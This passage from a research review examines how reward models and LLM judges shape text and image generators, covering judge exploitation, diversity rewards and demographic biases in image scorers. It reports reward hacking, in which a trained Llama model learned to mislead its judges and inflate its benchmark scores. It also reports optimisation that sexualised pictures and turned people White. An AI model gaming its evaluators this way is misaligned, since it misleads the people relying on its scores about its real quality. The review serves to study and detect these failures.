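Each judge then supplied the rewards for training small models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, with GRPO. During training, gpt-oss-120b acted as the "gold standard" and scored the models' answers to 1,000 new requests. If the judge's scores rise while the gold standard's fall, the model is exploiting a fault in the judge.

All the models trained with score-only judges eventually got lower scores from the gold standard, even though most got the maximum reward of 9 from their own judge. Larger judges only delayed the drop. Models trained with the main reasoning judges kept improving on both their own judge's scores and the gold standard's.

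The table compares five judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when two judges' scores match perfectly.

| Judge that gave the reward | Agreement with the gold standard | Trained models under the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics by the gold standard | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning not learned by imitation | 0.851 | Reward hacking |
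| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.859 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.893 | High scores |

Agreement on a fixed set of texts didn't predict which judges would work as rewards. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of the five and still failed. The two 4B judges had almost the same agreement, but one worked and the other failed. Most tests of automatic judges measure only this kind of agreement, so a developer can't use them to tell whether a judge is safe to train against.

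The high scores in the last two rows weren't evidence of quality either. Liu and colleagues read roughly 100 of the Llama model's answers and found that it had learned a consistent way to mislead the judge instead of doing what users had asked. The same method also misled the gold standard, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it.

The same trick worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. In Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and above DeepSeek R1 (89.2%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (72.5%). The trick isn't limited to creative writing. Although this model scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, another version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on them and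 90.8% on creative writing.

Only the researchers and language models judged these answers. The researchers' reading is enough to reject the 89.6% as a measure of writing quality, but not to estimate how often such failures occur. The other two models that Liu and colleagues trained scored lower on Arena-Hard. Scores under the gold standard rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, so a shorter experiment could have missed the problem.

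### Greetings judged by people

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the New Year or the purchase of a car, and had people assess the results. One reward came from a reward model trained on 7,896 pairs of greetings, which a group of language models had sorted by debating their strengths and weaknesses. The other came from an LLM judge that gave each greeting a 1 or a 0. The researchers had another model write bad greetings whose flaws were hard to spot, and used the judge's mistakes to revise the criteria in its instructions.

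Trained evaluators then judged greetings from each model, and the table gives the percentage they found acceptable. Fine-tuning here means training the model to imitate example greetings.

| Model | Common greetings | Ordinary greetings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 57.6 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| LLM judge as reward | 95.0 | 92.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward model | 94.6 | 91.2 |
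| Fine-tuning, then LLM judge as reward | 93.0 | 90.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, for comparison | 93.0 | 85.6 |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for most of the possible improvement. Training with the LLM judge's reward scored 5 to 6 points higher than fine-tuning alone. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with 500 greetings per column. If that is the sample size, these gains are about three times their standard error and probably real. Wei and colleagues also conclude that the LLM judge is a better reward than the reward model, but their best versions differ by only 0.4 and 1.2 points, which could easily be chance.

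The evaluators' marks combine creativity with four other qualities. Language and creativity each counted for 30% of the total, emotional effect and cultural fit for 15% each, and richness of content for 10%. Evaluators gave each quality 1 to 3 points, and a greeting passed if its weighted average was at least 2. A greeting could therefore pass with the lowest score for creativity if it got 3 for language and 2 for everything else. The pass rate also doesn't measure how varied the outputs are.

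In a test on 2,000 greetings, labelled by how often users had clicked on and copied them, the judge approved 97.7% of the popular ones and, by calculation, about 27% of the unpopular ones. Despite these errors, people liked the greetings that the model learned to write. The pass-or-fail reward may have helped, because under GRPO, once every answer to a prompt passes, none scores above average and those answers no longer push the model to change. Greetings are also short and follow strong conventions, which may leave less room to exploit a judge's errors than a long story does.

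### Rewards from expert edits

Professional writers' edits of AI paragraphs, described earlier, also provide pairs for training. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 such pairs, 1,000 of them for training, to build reward models for writing quality. The best model was a small network that learned both to pick the better paragraph in a pair and to predict a paragraph's score from 1 to 10.

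They tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five collections and report an accuracy of 74.3%, against 40.9% for a prompted GPT-4o and 64.3% for o3. This is a plain average of five very different results:

| Collection | What the pairs compare | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI texts | 99.8% |
| *Art or Artifice?* | Magazine and AI stories, and AI stories with each other | 80.6% |
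| Edited paragraphs | AI drafts and expert edits | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and trained imitators | 67.3% |
| LM Arena | AI answers, judged by site users | 51.0% |

An AI detector scored 100% on the first collection, so a program can get a perfect score there just by recognising human text. Without that collection, the reward model averages 67.9%. It does no better than chance on the last collection, which fits the earlier finding that experts and ordinary readers often prefer different texts.

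The researchers then tried the reward model on new writing. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models, fine-tuned on experts' edits, then produced 20 revisions of each draft. The program discarded revisions that scored below the draft and kept the highest-scoring one. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, the top revision and another revision chosen at random, with three writers judging each set.

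The top revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft, so most of the improvement came from choosing among the revisions rather than from revising. The writers preferred the higher-scoring text 66% of the time overall. A single writer did so about 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% when they were more than three points apart.

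This is good evidence that the reward model can help choose between drafts according to professionals' preferences. But the test used best-of-20 selection, so it doesn't show whether the reward model would stay reliable in reinforcement learning.

To compare AI writing with professional writing, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a second version of the reward model, adding 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, all labelled 10, and 80 published paragraphs by trained writers, all labelled 7.5. The new version gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and language models median scores of 4.8 to 6.6 when the prompts were short. The gap may reflect quality, but the labels also trained the reward model to score human prose highly. A language model trained on this reward could raise its score by copying superficial habits of published authors.

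*Weaver* (2024), a paper by the developers of a family of writing models, describes training the models to prefer good texts over deliberately flawed ones. Professional writers and editors supplied principles for different tasks, such as keeping a story's point of view consistent. The developers paired good texts with versions altered to break a principle, then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The flawed texts are easy to produce and their faults are known, but a model that learns to avoid these faults doesn't necessarily learn what makes a sound story memorable.

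### A word game with checkable answers

Games offer a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* trained Qwen3 models on a simplified version of Codenames. One player sees which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue that links several of them. For chair, altar and stage, the clue might be "platform". The other player sees only the board and the clue, and guesses the targets. The model practised both parts on 3,680 examples, with Gemini 2.5 Flash guessing from its clues. The reward was

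(targets guessed / all targets) − (non-targets guessed / all non-targets) − (guesses not on the board / all guesses)

If a board has four targets and five other words, and the guesses include three targets and one other word, the reward is 3/4 − 1/5 = 0.55. A clue gets a low reward if it is so vague that it also fits the wrong words, or if it obviously fits one target but misses the rest.

The researchers tested the models before and after training, using ten creativity benchmarks (23 measures in total) and four reasoning benchmarks. The table shows some results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

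| Measure | Before | After | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-sentence stories, creativity | 2.67 | 2.86 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Longer stories on EQ-Bench, out of 100 | 48.2 | 48.8 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Alternative Uses Task, creativity | 3.37 | 3.35 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Share of different words in 100 DAT lists | 25.9% | 28.3% | Count |
| Remote Associates Test | 34.3% | 35.1% | Answer key |
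| Matching captions to cartoons | 57.1% | 59.6% | Answer key |
| NYT Connections puzzles fully solved | 50.8% | 47.2% | Answer key |
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 80.0% | 66.7% | Answer key |

Twenty of the 23 creativity measures rose. If the measures were independent and equally likely to rise or fall, at least 20 would rise in about one in 4,000 experiments. But they aren't independent, because four come from the same set of stories and four from one benchmark on metaphors, and the comparison covers one trained model of each size. A small overall improvement is plausible, but most of the individual changes are too small to interpret. The drop in mathematics looks large but amounts to four problems out of 30.

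The fall on NYT Connections is odd because that puzzle also asks players to group linked words. After training, the model reasoned at greater length and reused a word, which the rules forbid, 17 times, up from seven. With reasoning switched off, it solved the same share of puzzles before and after training.

The smaller models gained mainly in reasoning. The share of distinct words in their DAT lists fell from 20.1% to 10.1% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 15.8% to 10.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model. So a reward that requires remote associations can still make a model's output more repetitive.

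No humans judged the stories or the uses. The researchers also didn't compare the word game with equally long training on another puzzle, so the gains may come from practice in reasoning or from reinforcement learning in general, rather than from word association.

### Multiplying quality by diversity

Scoring each answer separately does not reward a model for varying its answers, so several methods add diversity to the objective. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds terms for novelty, diversity, surprise and quality to preference training on 42,058 pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer had received a higher creativity score. It measures novelty against other answers to the same prompt, so an idea can count as novel even if it is common elsewhere. It measures surprise with another language model, Gemma 2 27B. Rewarding surprise could be risky, since readers of recent AI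 stories gave slightly lower ratings to text that was hard for a language model to predict.

The way the terms are combined also matters. Suppose quality and diversity each range from 0 to 1:

| Set of answers | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but nearly identical | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Varied nonsense | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Fairly good and fairly varied | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

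The sum is highest for the repetitive set and equal for the other two. The product is highest for the third set by a clear margin. If the reward is Q × D, raising diversity by 0.1 adds 0.1 × Q. The reward rises by 0.06 for the third set but only 0.005 for the nonsense, so a model can't gain much reward by improving one factor while the other stays near zero.

When the reward is the product of quality and diversity, a model can still increase it by lowering one, as long as the other grows by a large enough percentage. If diversity doubles, the reward falls only if quality drops by more than half.

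In *Creative Priming* (2026), Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues compared ways of using such rewards. One of their baselines, Diversified GRPO, trains a model directly on each answer's quality multiplied by its average semantic distance from the other answers in its group. They adapted the idea from *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), in which Chung and colleagues built diversity into preference training. Another baseline, DARLING, clusters answers that mean the same thing and gives a higher reward to answers in small clusters.

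Albalak and colleagues argue that both methods face a paradox, because rewarding an original answer makes the model more likely to repeat it, and then it is no longer original. In creative priming, a separate model writes a short hint for each prompt, and the answering model receives both. Only the hint writer learns from the reward. For a prompt about what a time traveller notices first, one hint was to focus on an object that shouldn't exist in that era, and the answer described an ancient obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal in its cracks.

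During training, the hint writer produces eight hints per prompt, and the answering model writes eight answers from each hint. The reward is the product of six factors. Three measure the answers: how good they are and how far they depart from the original model's answers, how much answers to the same hint differ from one another, and how much they differ from answers to other hints. The other three measure how useful the hints are, how much they differ from one another, and how well they suit the prompt.

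The test used the 100 real-world prompts in NoveltyBench, with 64 answers to each. The last column counts answers that were distinct, passed a quality threshold and were different enough from the original model's answers. All three trained methods in the table were rewarded for departing from the original model.

| Method | Quality, out of 100 | Distinct answers | Distinct, good and unlike the original |
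|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 90.5 | 18.1 | – |
| Hints from an untrained model | 91.7 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Diversified GRPO | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Diversified GRPO multiplies quality by diversity, so a model can trade one for the other. Its answers became much more varied but clearly worse. The formula for quality may have encouraged this trade. It passes the reward model's score s through the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^−(s + 5)), which is already 0.993 at s = 0. An answer whose score drops from 5 to 0 therefore loses less than 1% of its quality factor, and a slight increase in diversity is enough to compensate. DARLING used the reward model's score without this function, and quality fell much less. However, the two methods also measure diversity differently, and DARLING trained for five times as many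 passes through the data.

When Diversified GRPO's group size rose from 8 to 64 samples per prompt, average quality fell further, to 69.1, and the number of distinct answers dropped to 24.5. This fits the idea of a paradox, but the cause could also be a flaw in this particular reward.

The hints also worked with models that were not used in the training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average number of distinct answers out of 64 rose from 2.8 to 28.5, and the quality score rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Giving each answer its own hint would be expected to add some variety, but on Qwen3-8B most of the gain came from training the hint writer, since hints from an untrained model added only about two distinct answers.

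All these quality scores come from a language model. The scoring model and the embedding used to measure diversity were different from those used in training, which makes simple overfitting less likely. But Liu and colleagues' results show that a trained model can still get inflated scores from a judge that wasn't used in training. Keeping the answering model frozen reduces this risk, but the hints could still steer it towards text that judges overrate.

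*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses no reward. It fine-tunes a model to write more like an untuned base model for parts of its answer. Human annotators rated the resulting stories as more creative than those of the ordinary assistant models in 70.3% of cases. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* further pre-trains the model on varied creative writing before applying a reward, because reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do.

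### Do raters' tastes cause stock answers?

If assistant training makes models repetitive, annotators' preferences may be part of the cause. The 2025 paper that introduced Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method, calls this cause typicality bias. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to prefer text to which a base model assigns high probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers. A reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would therefore also learn this bias, and collecting more preferences wouldn't remove it.

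A short derivation shows how a mild bias can have a large effect. Preference training usually maximises the reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose strength is β. If the starting model gives answer y the probability p(y), the ideal trained model gives it a probability proportional to

p(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose the reward is the answer's quality q(y) plus a bonus for familiarity, α log p(y). Substituting this gives

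p(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(q(y)/β)

Three equally good metaphors might start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 5, and training changes the probabilities to 92%, 7% and 1%. The raters only slightly preferred the familiar metaphor, but training nearly eliminated the other two.

Some evidence fits this account. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites studies in which models trained on human feedback produced less diverse output than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. It also cites studies in which base models did better at creative writing and other tasks that call for unpredictable output. A study cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After this training, models gave only one kind of answer to 40% to 79% of the questions on the TruthfulQA test. But those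 questions are factual, so one consistent answer is often right.

Other findings are harder to explain by raters' tastes:

- *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some model families lose the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Depending on the model and the data, answers can even be more varied than the human texts they are meant to match.
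- Hamilton and Mimno, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, traced one stock pattern, a lighthouse story with a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. A model can learn a cliché simply by imitating many examples of it.
- The Codenames reward involved no human preferences, yet the two smaller models' DAT lists became more repetitive. GRPO also settled on one of four equally good peaks in the navigation task described in the first section, where the reward was exactly known.

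*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a more extreme case. When models chose between options that should have been equally likely, they picked the same one in more than 94% of attempts. On some tasks the gap between options exceeded 14 in natural log units, or odds of over a million to one. The exponent in the formula above would have to be about 20 to produce that gap from a base model that favoured one option by two to one. Typicality bias could produce such an exponent only if it were very strong or the penalty β very weak. The paper instead attributes the problem to training on instructions.

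Typicality bias is therefore a plausible contributor, but it can't be the only cause of repetitive answers. *Narrative Flattening* notes that studies of creative writing usually compare a base model with one finished assistant, which hides the effect of each training stage. A more direct test would train two copies of a model on human preferences, one of them using pairs balanced so that the more probable text wins only half the time. LitBench balanced its pairs for length in the same way. If the copy trained on balanced pairs kept much more of its variety, raters' preference for probable text would be the likely reason.

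Models can still produce some variety after training. In Verbalized Sampling, a prompt requests several answers and their probabilities, and a program then picks one answer at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee. The method needs no further training, but it relies on the model's stated probabilities, and the less likely jokes may also be less funny.

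## Training experiments with scores for images

Image generators can exploit a score as language models do, and people can often see the result at a glance. A developer can try to raise an image's score by retraining the generator, or by searching for better starting noise without changing the generator.

### Two ways to raise a score

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. In 2023, Kevin Black and colleagues introduced DDPO, an early method for training these models by reinforcement learning. DDPO treats each noise-removal step as a decision. The model generates a batch of images, a program scores each finished image, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. According to Hong and colleagues, one of DDPO's rewards was the LAION aesthetic score, and another compared the prompt with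 a model's caption of the image.

DDPO needs only the scores. Methods such as ReFL and DRaFT also use the scorer's gradient, which shows how a small change to the image would change its score, and pass it back through the generator. This is efficient, but some researchers suspect that it makes reward hacking easier, because the generator learns directly which changes raise the score.

ReNO, the noise search described earlier, changes the noise ε at each update:

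new ε = ε + η ∇[K(ε) + λR(G(ε, p), p)]

Here G(ε, p) is the image that the generator makes from noise ε and prompt p, R is its score, and λ sets how much the score counts. K favours noise that still looks random, and η is the size of the update. The method was designed for generators that produce an image in a single step.

Both methods move images in whatever direction raises the score, so a noise search can show what a scorer rewards using little compute. Training can change images in the same way. For example, faces became more attractive both in Mannering and colleagues' noise search and in experiments that changed the weights. The effects may differ in size, because a noise search improves one picture and then ends, while changes to the weights build up over thousands of prompts and affect every later picture. A noise search also can't show whether training would make the generator repetitive,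 because it doesn't change the generator.

### Faults that every reward missed

In a January 2026 study, Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPS, and its pictures became garish, as described in the first section. They also tried three other rewards: Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are present; ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and the detector. Training ran for about 3,000 steps, but the HPS run's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

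Each reward raised scores of its own kind and lowered others. Training on HPS also raised the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and ORM scores. Training on the detector or ORM did the reverse. PickScore and two other held-out scores didn't rise consistently under any of the rewards.

The HPS reward led to vivid colours, while the detector and ORM rewards led to plain scenes built around one object, which the researchers found less varied. Some faults appeared under all four rewards, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

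The scorers are poor at detecting such faults. In the study's 202 pairs of clean and faulty images, the LAION predictor scored the clean image higher only 42% of the time. ImageReward did best of the existing scorers, at 68%. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, presumably because a faulty object, such as a bent racket, is still recognisable.

As a remedy, Hong and colleagues use ArtifactReward, which scores an image by prompting a multimodal model with a question about whether the image contains unrealistic faults. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. An automatic procedure rewrote the question several times, using the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled images, and the final wording includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. ArtifactReward reached 80% on the 202 pairs. That figure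 may be too high because the question was tuned on images of the same kind.

The researchers then added ArtifactReward to the training. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings of pictures by the two sizes of Janus-Pro (higher is better).

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
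| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Training with HPS alone lowered realism only in the larger model. The smaller model's pictures were so unrealistic at the start that GPT-4o rated them more realistic after training, despite the garish colours. ArtifactReward raised realism in both models, with some loss in aesthetics. These ratings and those on a second benchmark all came from models, so they don't show whether people would see fewer faults. Because ArtifactReward is also a multimodal judge, training could favour faults that such judges tend to miss.

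### When one score rises and others fall

In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) searched for noise that would raise the LAION aesthetic score, which was their only target score. They used a one-step version of the generator FLUX and prompts that named animals. Without a safeguard, the aesthetic score kept rising over 500 updates while HPSv2 and ImageReward scores fell, and the pictures began to look like cartoons. The aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so the other two scores may have fallen partly because the pictures matched their prompts less closely.

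The same score did no such damage when it was used only to choose between ordinary outputs. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained two generators for inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture). Each generator made 16 versions per prompt, and a scorer picked the best and worst as a training pair for DPO. When the aesthetic predictor picked the pairs, HPSv2, ImageReward and GPT-4 scores all rose slightly for both generators on both benchmarks. The predictor seems usable for sorting pictures that a generator already makes, but a poor target to optimize over hundreds of updates.

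The inpainting study tested nine scorers in this way, and the researchers compared the resulting pictures by eye. Training on HPSv2's choices gave bright light, dense detail and vivid colours, while training on PickScore's gave dim light, simple compositions and muted colours. Which scorer gave better results depended on the generator. BrushNet's pictures were already vibrant before training, and GPT-4's rating of them rose from 79.4 to 82.7 with PickScore but only to 79.9 with HPSv2. FLUX.1 Fill's pictures were plainer to begin with, and HPSv2 did slightly better there (84.7 against 84.2). With more training data, GPT-4's ratings of the HPSv2-trained models fell even as other scorers' ratings kept rising.

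*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes related colour biases. HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with reddish tones, PickScore to those with purple tones, and ImageReward to those with overexposed areas. The paper also cites work in which such scorers gave higher scores to smooth images with little detail, which seems to contradict the inpainting result. Both could be true if HPSv2 gives high scores to scenes full of objects but adds little for fine texture such as pores or fabric.

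### Sexualised pictures

Optimising for a reward sometimes changes images in ways that are more harmful than a colour cast. *Bias at the End of the Score* (April 2026) used ReNO to test how optimising for different scorers changes pictures of people. The researchers ran 100 updates per image on three one-step generators, with PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP or the LAION predictor as the reward.

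A noise search can change a picture for reasons unrelated to people's preferences, so the study included a baseline reward that isn't learned from data. The baseline measures fine detail in an image with a calculation similar to that used in JPEG compression. The paper's main text says that the baseline rewards fine detail, but the formula in the appendix rewards its absence. Neither version contains information about race or gender, but the researchers acknowledge that the baseline could still have unintended biases.

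The first test used prompts for full-body photographs that named the person's gender and, often, their ethnicity and an everyday situation, such as eating a pizza or holding a book. A classifier assigned each image one of four levels of sexual or otherwise unsafe content, and the researchers flagged every image above the lowest level. With PickScore as the reward, the share of flagged images rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The largest rise for any pairing of scorer and generator was 25 points, with PickScore and PixArt-α.

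The researchers also measured how much of the visible person, excluding the face, was bare skin, because the flagged share included even mildly suggestive images and so couldn't alone show how serious the changes were. Under PickScore, the proportion of bare skin rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Their examples include undressing, sexualised poses and nudity, none of which was requested in the prompts.

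PickScore's training data may contribute to the problem. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. But the experiment didn't include retraining PickScore without sexual images, so it can't confirm this explanation.

### Changes of race and gender

The second test used prompts that did not specify race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The researchers first searched for starting noise that would make the prompt produce a person of a chosen race and gender, such as an Asian woman. The search often failed, so the 1,800 starting images were unbalanced, with 1,114 classified as White, 461 as Black, 147 as Asian and 78 as Latino. ReNO then raised each image's score.

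To classify the images, the researchers averaged the CLIP embeddings of portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender, and assigned each generated image to the nearest average. The table shows the percentage classified as White after optimisation. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, covers all 1,800 images, of which 62% were classified as White before optimisation.

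| Reward | Started as Asian | Started as Black | Started as Latino | Started as White | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93 | 86 | 88 | 99 | 95 |
| ImageReward | 84 | 80 | 64 | 97 | 90 |
| CLIP | 40 | 33 | 36 | 87 | 67 |
| PickScore | 31 | 8 | 24 | 78 | 54 |
| LAION predictor | 16 | 6 | 38 | 64 | 44 |
| Baseline | 15 | 10 | 33 | 90 | 61 |

With HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of the images that initially showed Black people ended up showing White people. The noise search alone doesn't explain this, because the baseline left the overall share of White people almost unchanged. PickScore and the LAION predictor instead lowered that share, although PickScore had the worst results for sexualised content.

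Whether a score is raised or lowered affects the race of the people shown, and not just how much the pictures change. The researchers lowered each score with the same settings to check whether raising HPS and ImageReward might only have changed the pictures more, making the generators return to the people they usually draw. When the scores were lowered, only about 24% of images that started as Black changed to White under HPS, and 21% under ImageReward.

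Under ImageReward, 39% of images that started as female also ended up as male, and 10% of those that started as male ended up as female. The baseline's figures were 9% and 3%.

Both tests relied on automatic classifiers. The researchers rejected skin tone as a measure because it was too sensitive to lighting, but a CLIP embedding may be sensitive to lighting too. If HPS makes pictures brighter, as it did in the inpainting experiment, some faces could move towards the "White" average without otherwise changing. The study's example pictures show more obvious changes, but a panel comparing the images before and after would give a better estimate.

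Another limit is that the experiments used one-step generators, which are compressed copies of slower models and have biases of their own. The researchers didn't train any generator's weights, so the percentages don't predict what HPS would do in a full training run.

### Scores for matched pictures

To check whether the scorers themselves favour some groups, the researchers took three collections of matched pictures. Each set shows people who differ mainly in race or gender, for instance as the same kind of worker in a similar setting. Five scorers, with VQAScore in place of the LAION predictor, rated the pictures against prompts about personality, social status, beliefs and occupations. The researchers put all scores on a common scale and fitted

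score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

for each prompt. If β₂ is far from zero, the scorer treats men and women differently for that prompt.

HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt described someone as "dishonest". A scorer that had only learned flattering stereotypes of White people would rank their pictures lower for unflattering words. VQAScore, which measures the match between image and text, showed that pattern, ranking pictures of White people highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones.

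Occupations produced most of the largest gender gaps. Scorers tended to rate men higher in jobs that US labour statistics show are mostly male, and women higher in mostly female ones. Men also scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female jobs, but the reverse didn't happen. The gaps were smaller in the collection where pictures included uniforms and workplaces. A scorer may rely on gender more when a picture has little else to connect a face with a job.

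The HPS and ImageReward rankings match the changes in the noise search, which makes both results more credible. But the matched pictures sometimes also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, which could explain some of the gaps in the scoring tests. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* reports a penalty for edited pixels that could also explain some gaps, but it wouldn't explain why raising HPS turned most of the people in newly generated pictures White.

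This is also the clearest measurement of lost variety in these image experiments, although it covers only one kind of variety. Hong and colleagues mention that DRaFT's developers saw trained models lose diversity and settle into a visual style specific to the reward. That observation and Hong and colleagues' own remark about less varied scenes both come from looking at pictures. A direct test would be to generate many images per prompt before and after training and count how many differ in subject, layout or style, as NoveltyBench does for text.

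### Limits on how far images can move

Regularisation adds a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. When the generator's weights are trained, the penalty usually applies to differences from the original generator. In a noise search, it keeps the noise statistically similar to the noise used to train the generator.

ReNO's penalty mainly controls the overall size of the noise values, which is a weak restriction. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, as random noise should, but it is obviously a pattern. Hwang and colleagues therefore also penalise noise whose frequency spectrum differs from that of random values. At the same number of updates, their method reached higher aesthetic scores than ReNO's penalty, and also scored higher on HPSv2 and ImageReward. The held-out scores stopped falling, but no people rated the pictures.

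Stopping early is simpler. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator to raise only its CLIP score and tracked HPS and HP, another human preference score:

| Training steps | CLIP | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +3.4% | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| 300 | +6.6% | −2.6% | −1.0% |
| 400 | +7.3% | −2.8% | −4.4% |

Stopping at step 200 would have kept nearly half of the CLIP gain with almost no loss in the other two. A developer can identify this stopping point only by tracking scores that aren't part of the reward, and even those can miss the same flaws as the reward.

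### Several rewards together

If HPSv2 pushes pictures towards brightness and PickScore towards dimness, combining them might cancel the two biases. The inpainting study tested this by averaging the rankings of all its scorers. GPT-4 rated the resulting BrushNet model 82.2 and the FLUX model 84.6, each close to the rating of the same model trained on the better single scorer, so a developer wouldn't need to know in advance which bias suits the generator. Thirty volunteers also preferred the FLUX version to each of eight other inpainting systems, choosing it in 47% to 84% of comparisons. Those systems didn't include the same model trained on a single scorer, so the volunteers' choices don't show that combining scorers helped.

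Ba and colleagues argue that adding up weighted scores isn't enough. The usual loss is a constant C minus the weighted sum. They blame reward hacking partly on using the same C for prompts whose best possible scores differ. But a constant has no gradient, so changing C wouldn't affect training. The problem is that this loss keeps pushing the generator toward higher scores, even when its images for a prompt are already as good as they can be.

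Their method gives each prompt its own target. The generator draws 50 images, and the program keeps those that no other image beats on all scores. If three images score (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.6) on two scorers, the third drops out because the second is better on both. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards those of the images it kept. At intervals, GPT-4o checks the images for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the program removes the responsible scorer and returns to an earlier checkpoint. On 200 test samples, GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human experts 90.5% of the time.

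After training, 17.1% of images beat the original generator's on all four scores, compared with 13.4% for the best weighted sum. If each score were independently as likely to rise as to fall, 6.3% of images would improve on all four by chance. The method clearly did better than that, but most images still got worse on at least one score.

Ten people also compared the images. They preferred the new method's images to the original generator's in 76% of cases, to those from a weighted sum of four scores in 80%, and to those from training on HP alone in 61%. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/93, which suggests far fewer comparisons per rival than the study's 300 prompts. Training on HP alone came closest to the new method. HP had predicted people's choices with 88% accuracy in an earlier test, compared with 60% for CLIP, so adding weaker scorers to a good one may make the results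 worse.

### Relative rewards and personal taste

Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), the method of Shen, Li and colleagues, scores each image twice with the same scorer, once with "Realistic photo" added to the prompt and once with a phrase for an unwanted look, such as "CG Render". The reward is the first score minus the second. If an image scores 8 with the first phrase and 7 with the second, the reward is 1, and it stays 1 if making the image redder adds 2 points to both scores. The subtraction removes any bias that is the same for both phrases, but not one that depends on the phrase. For example, if the scorer associates realistic photographs with brown tones, training can still turn images brown.

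The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with SRPO and with three standard methods. Ten trained annotators then rated pictures for 500 prompts, with five people judging each. The last three columns give the percentage rated "excellent".

| Training method | HPSv2.1 score | ImageReward score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
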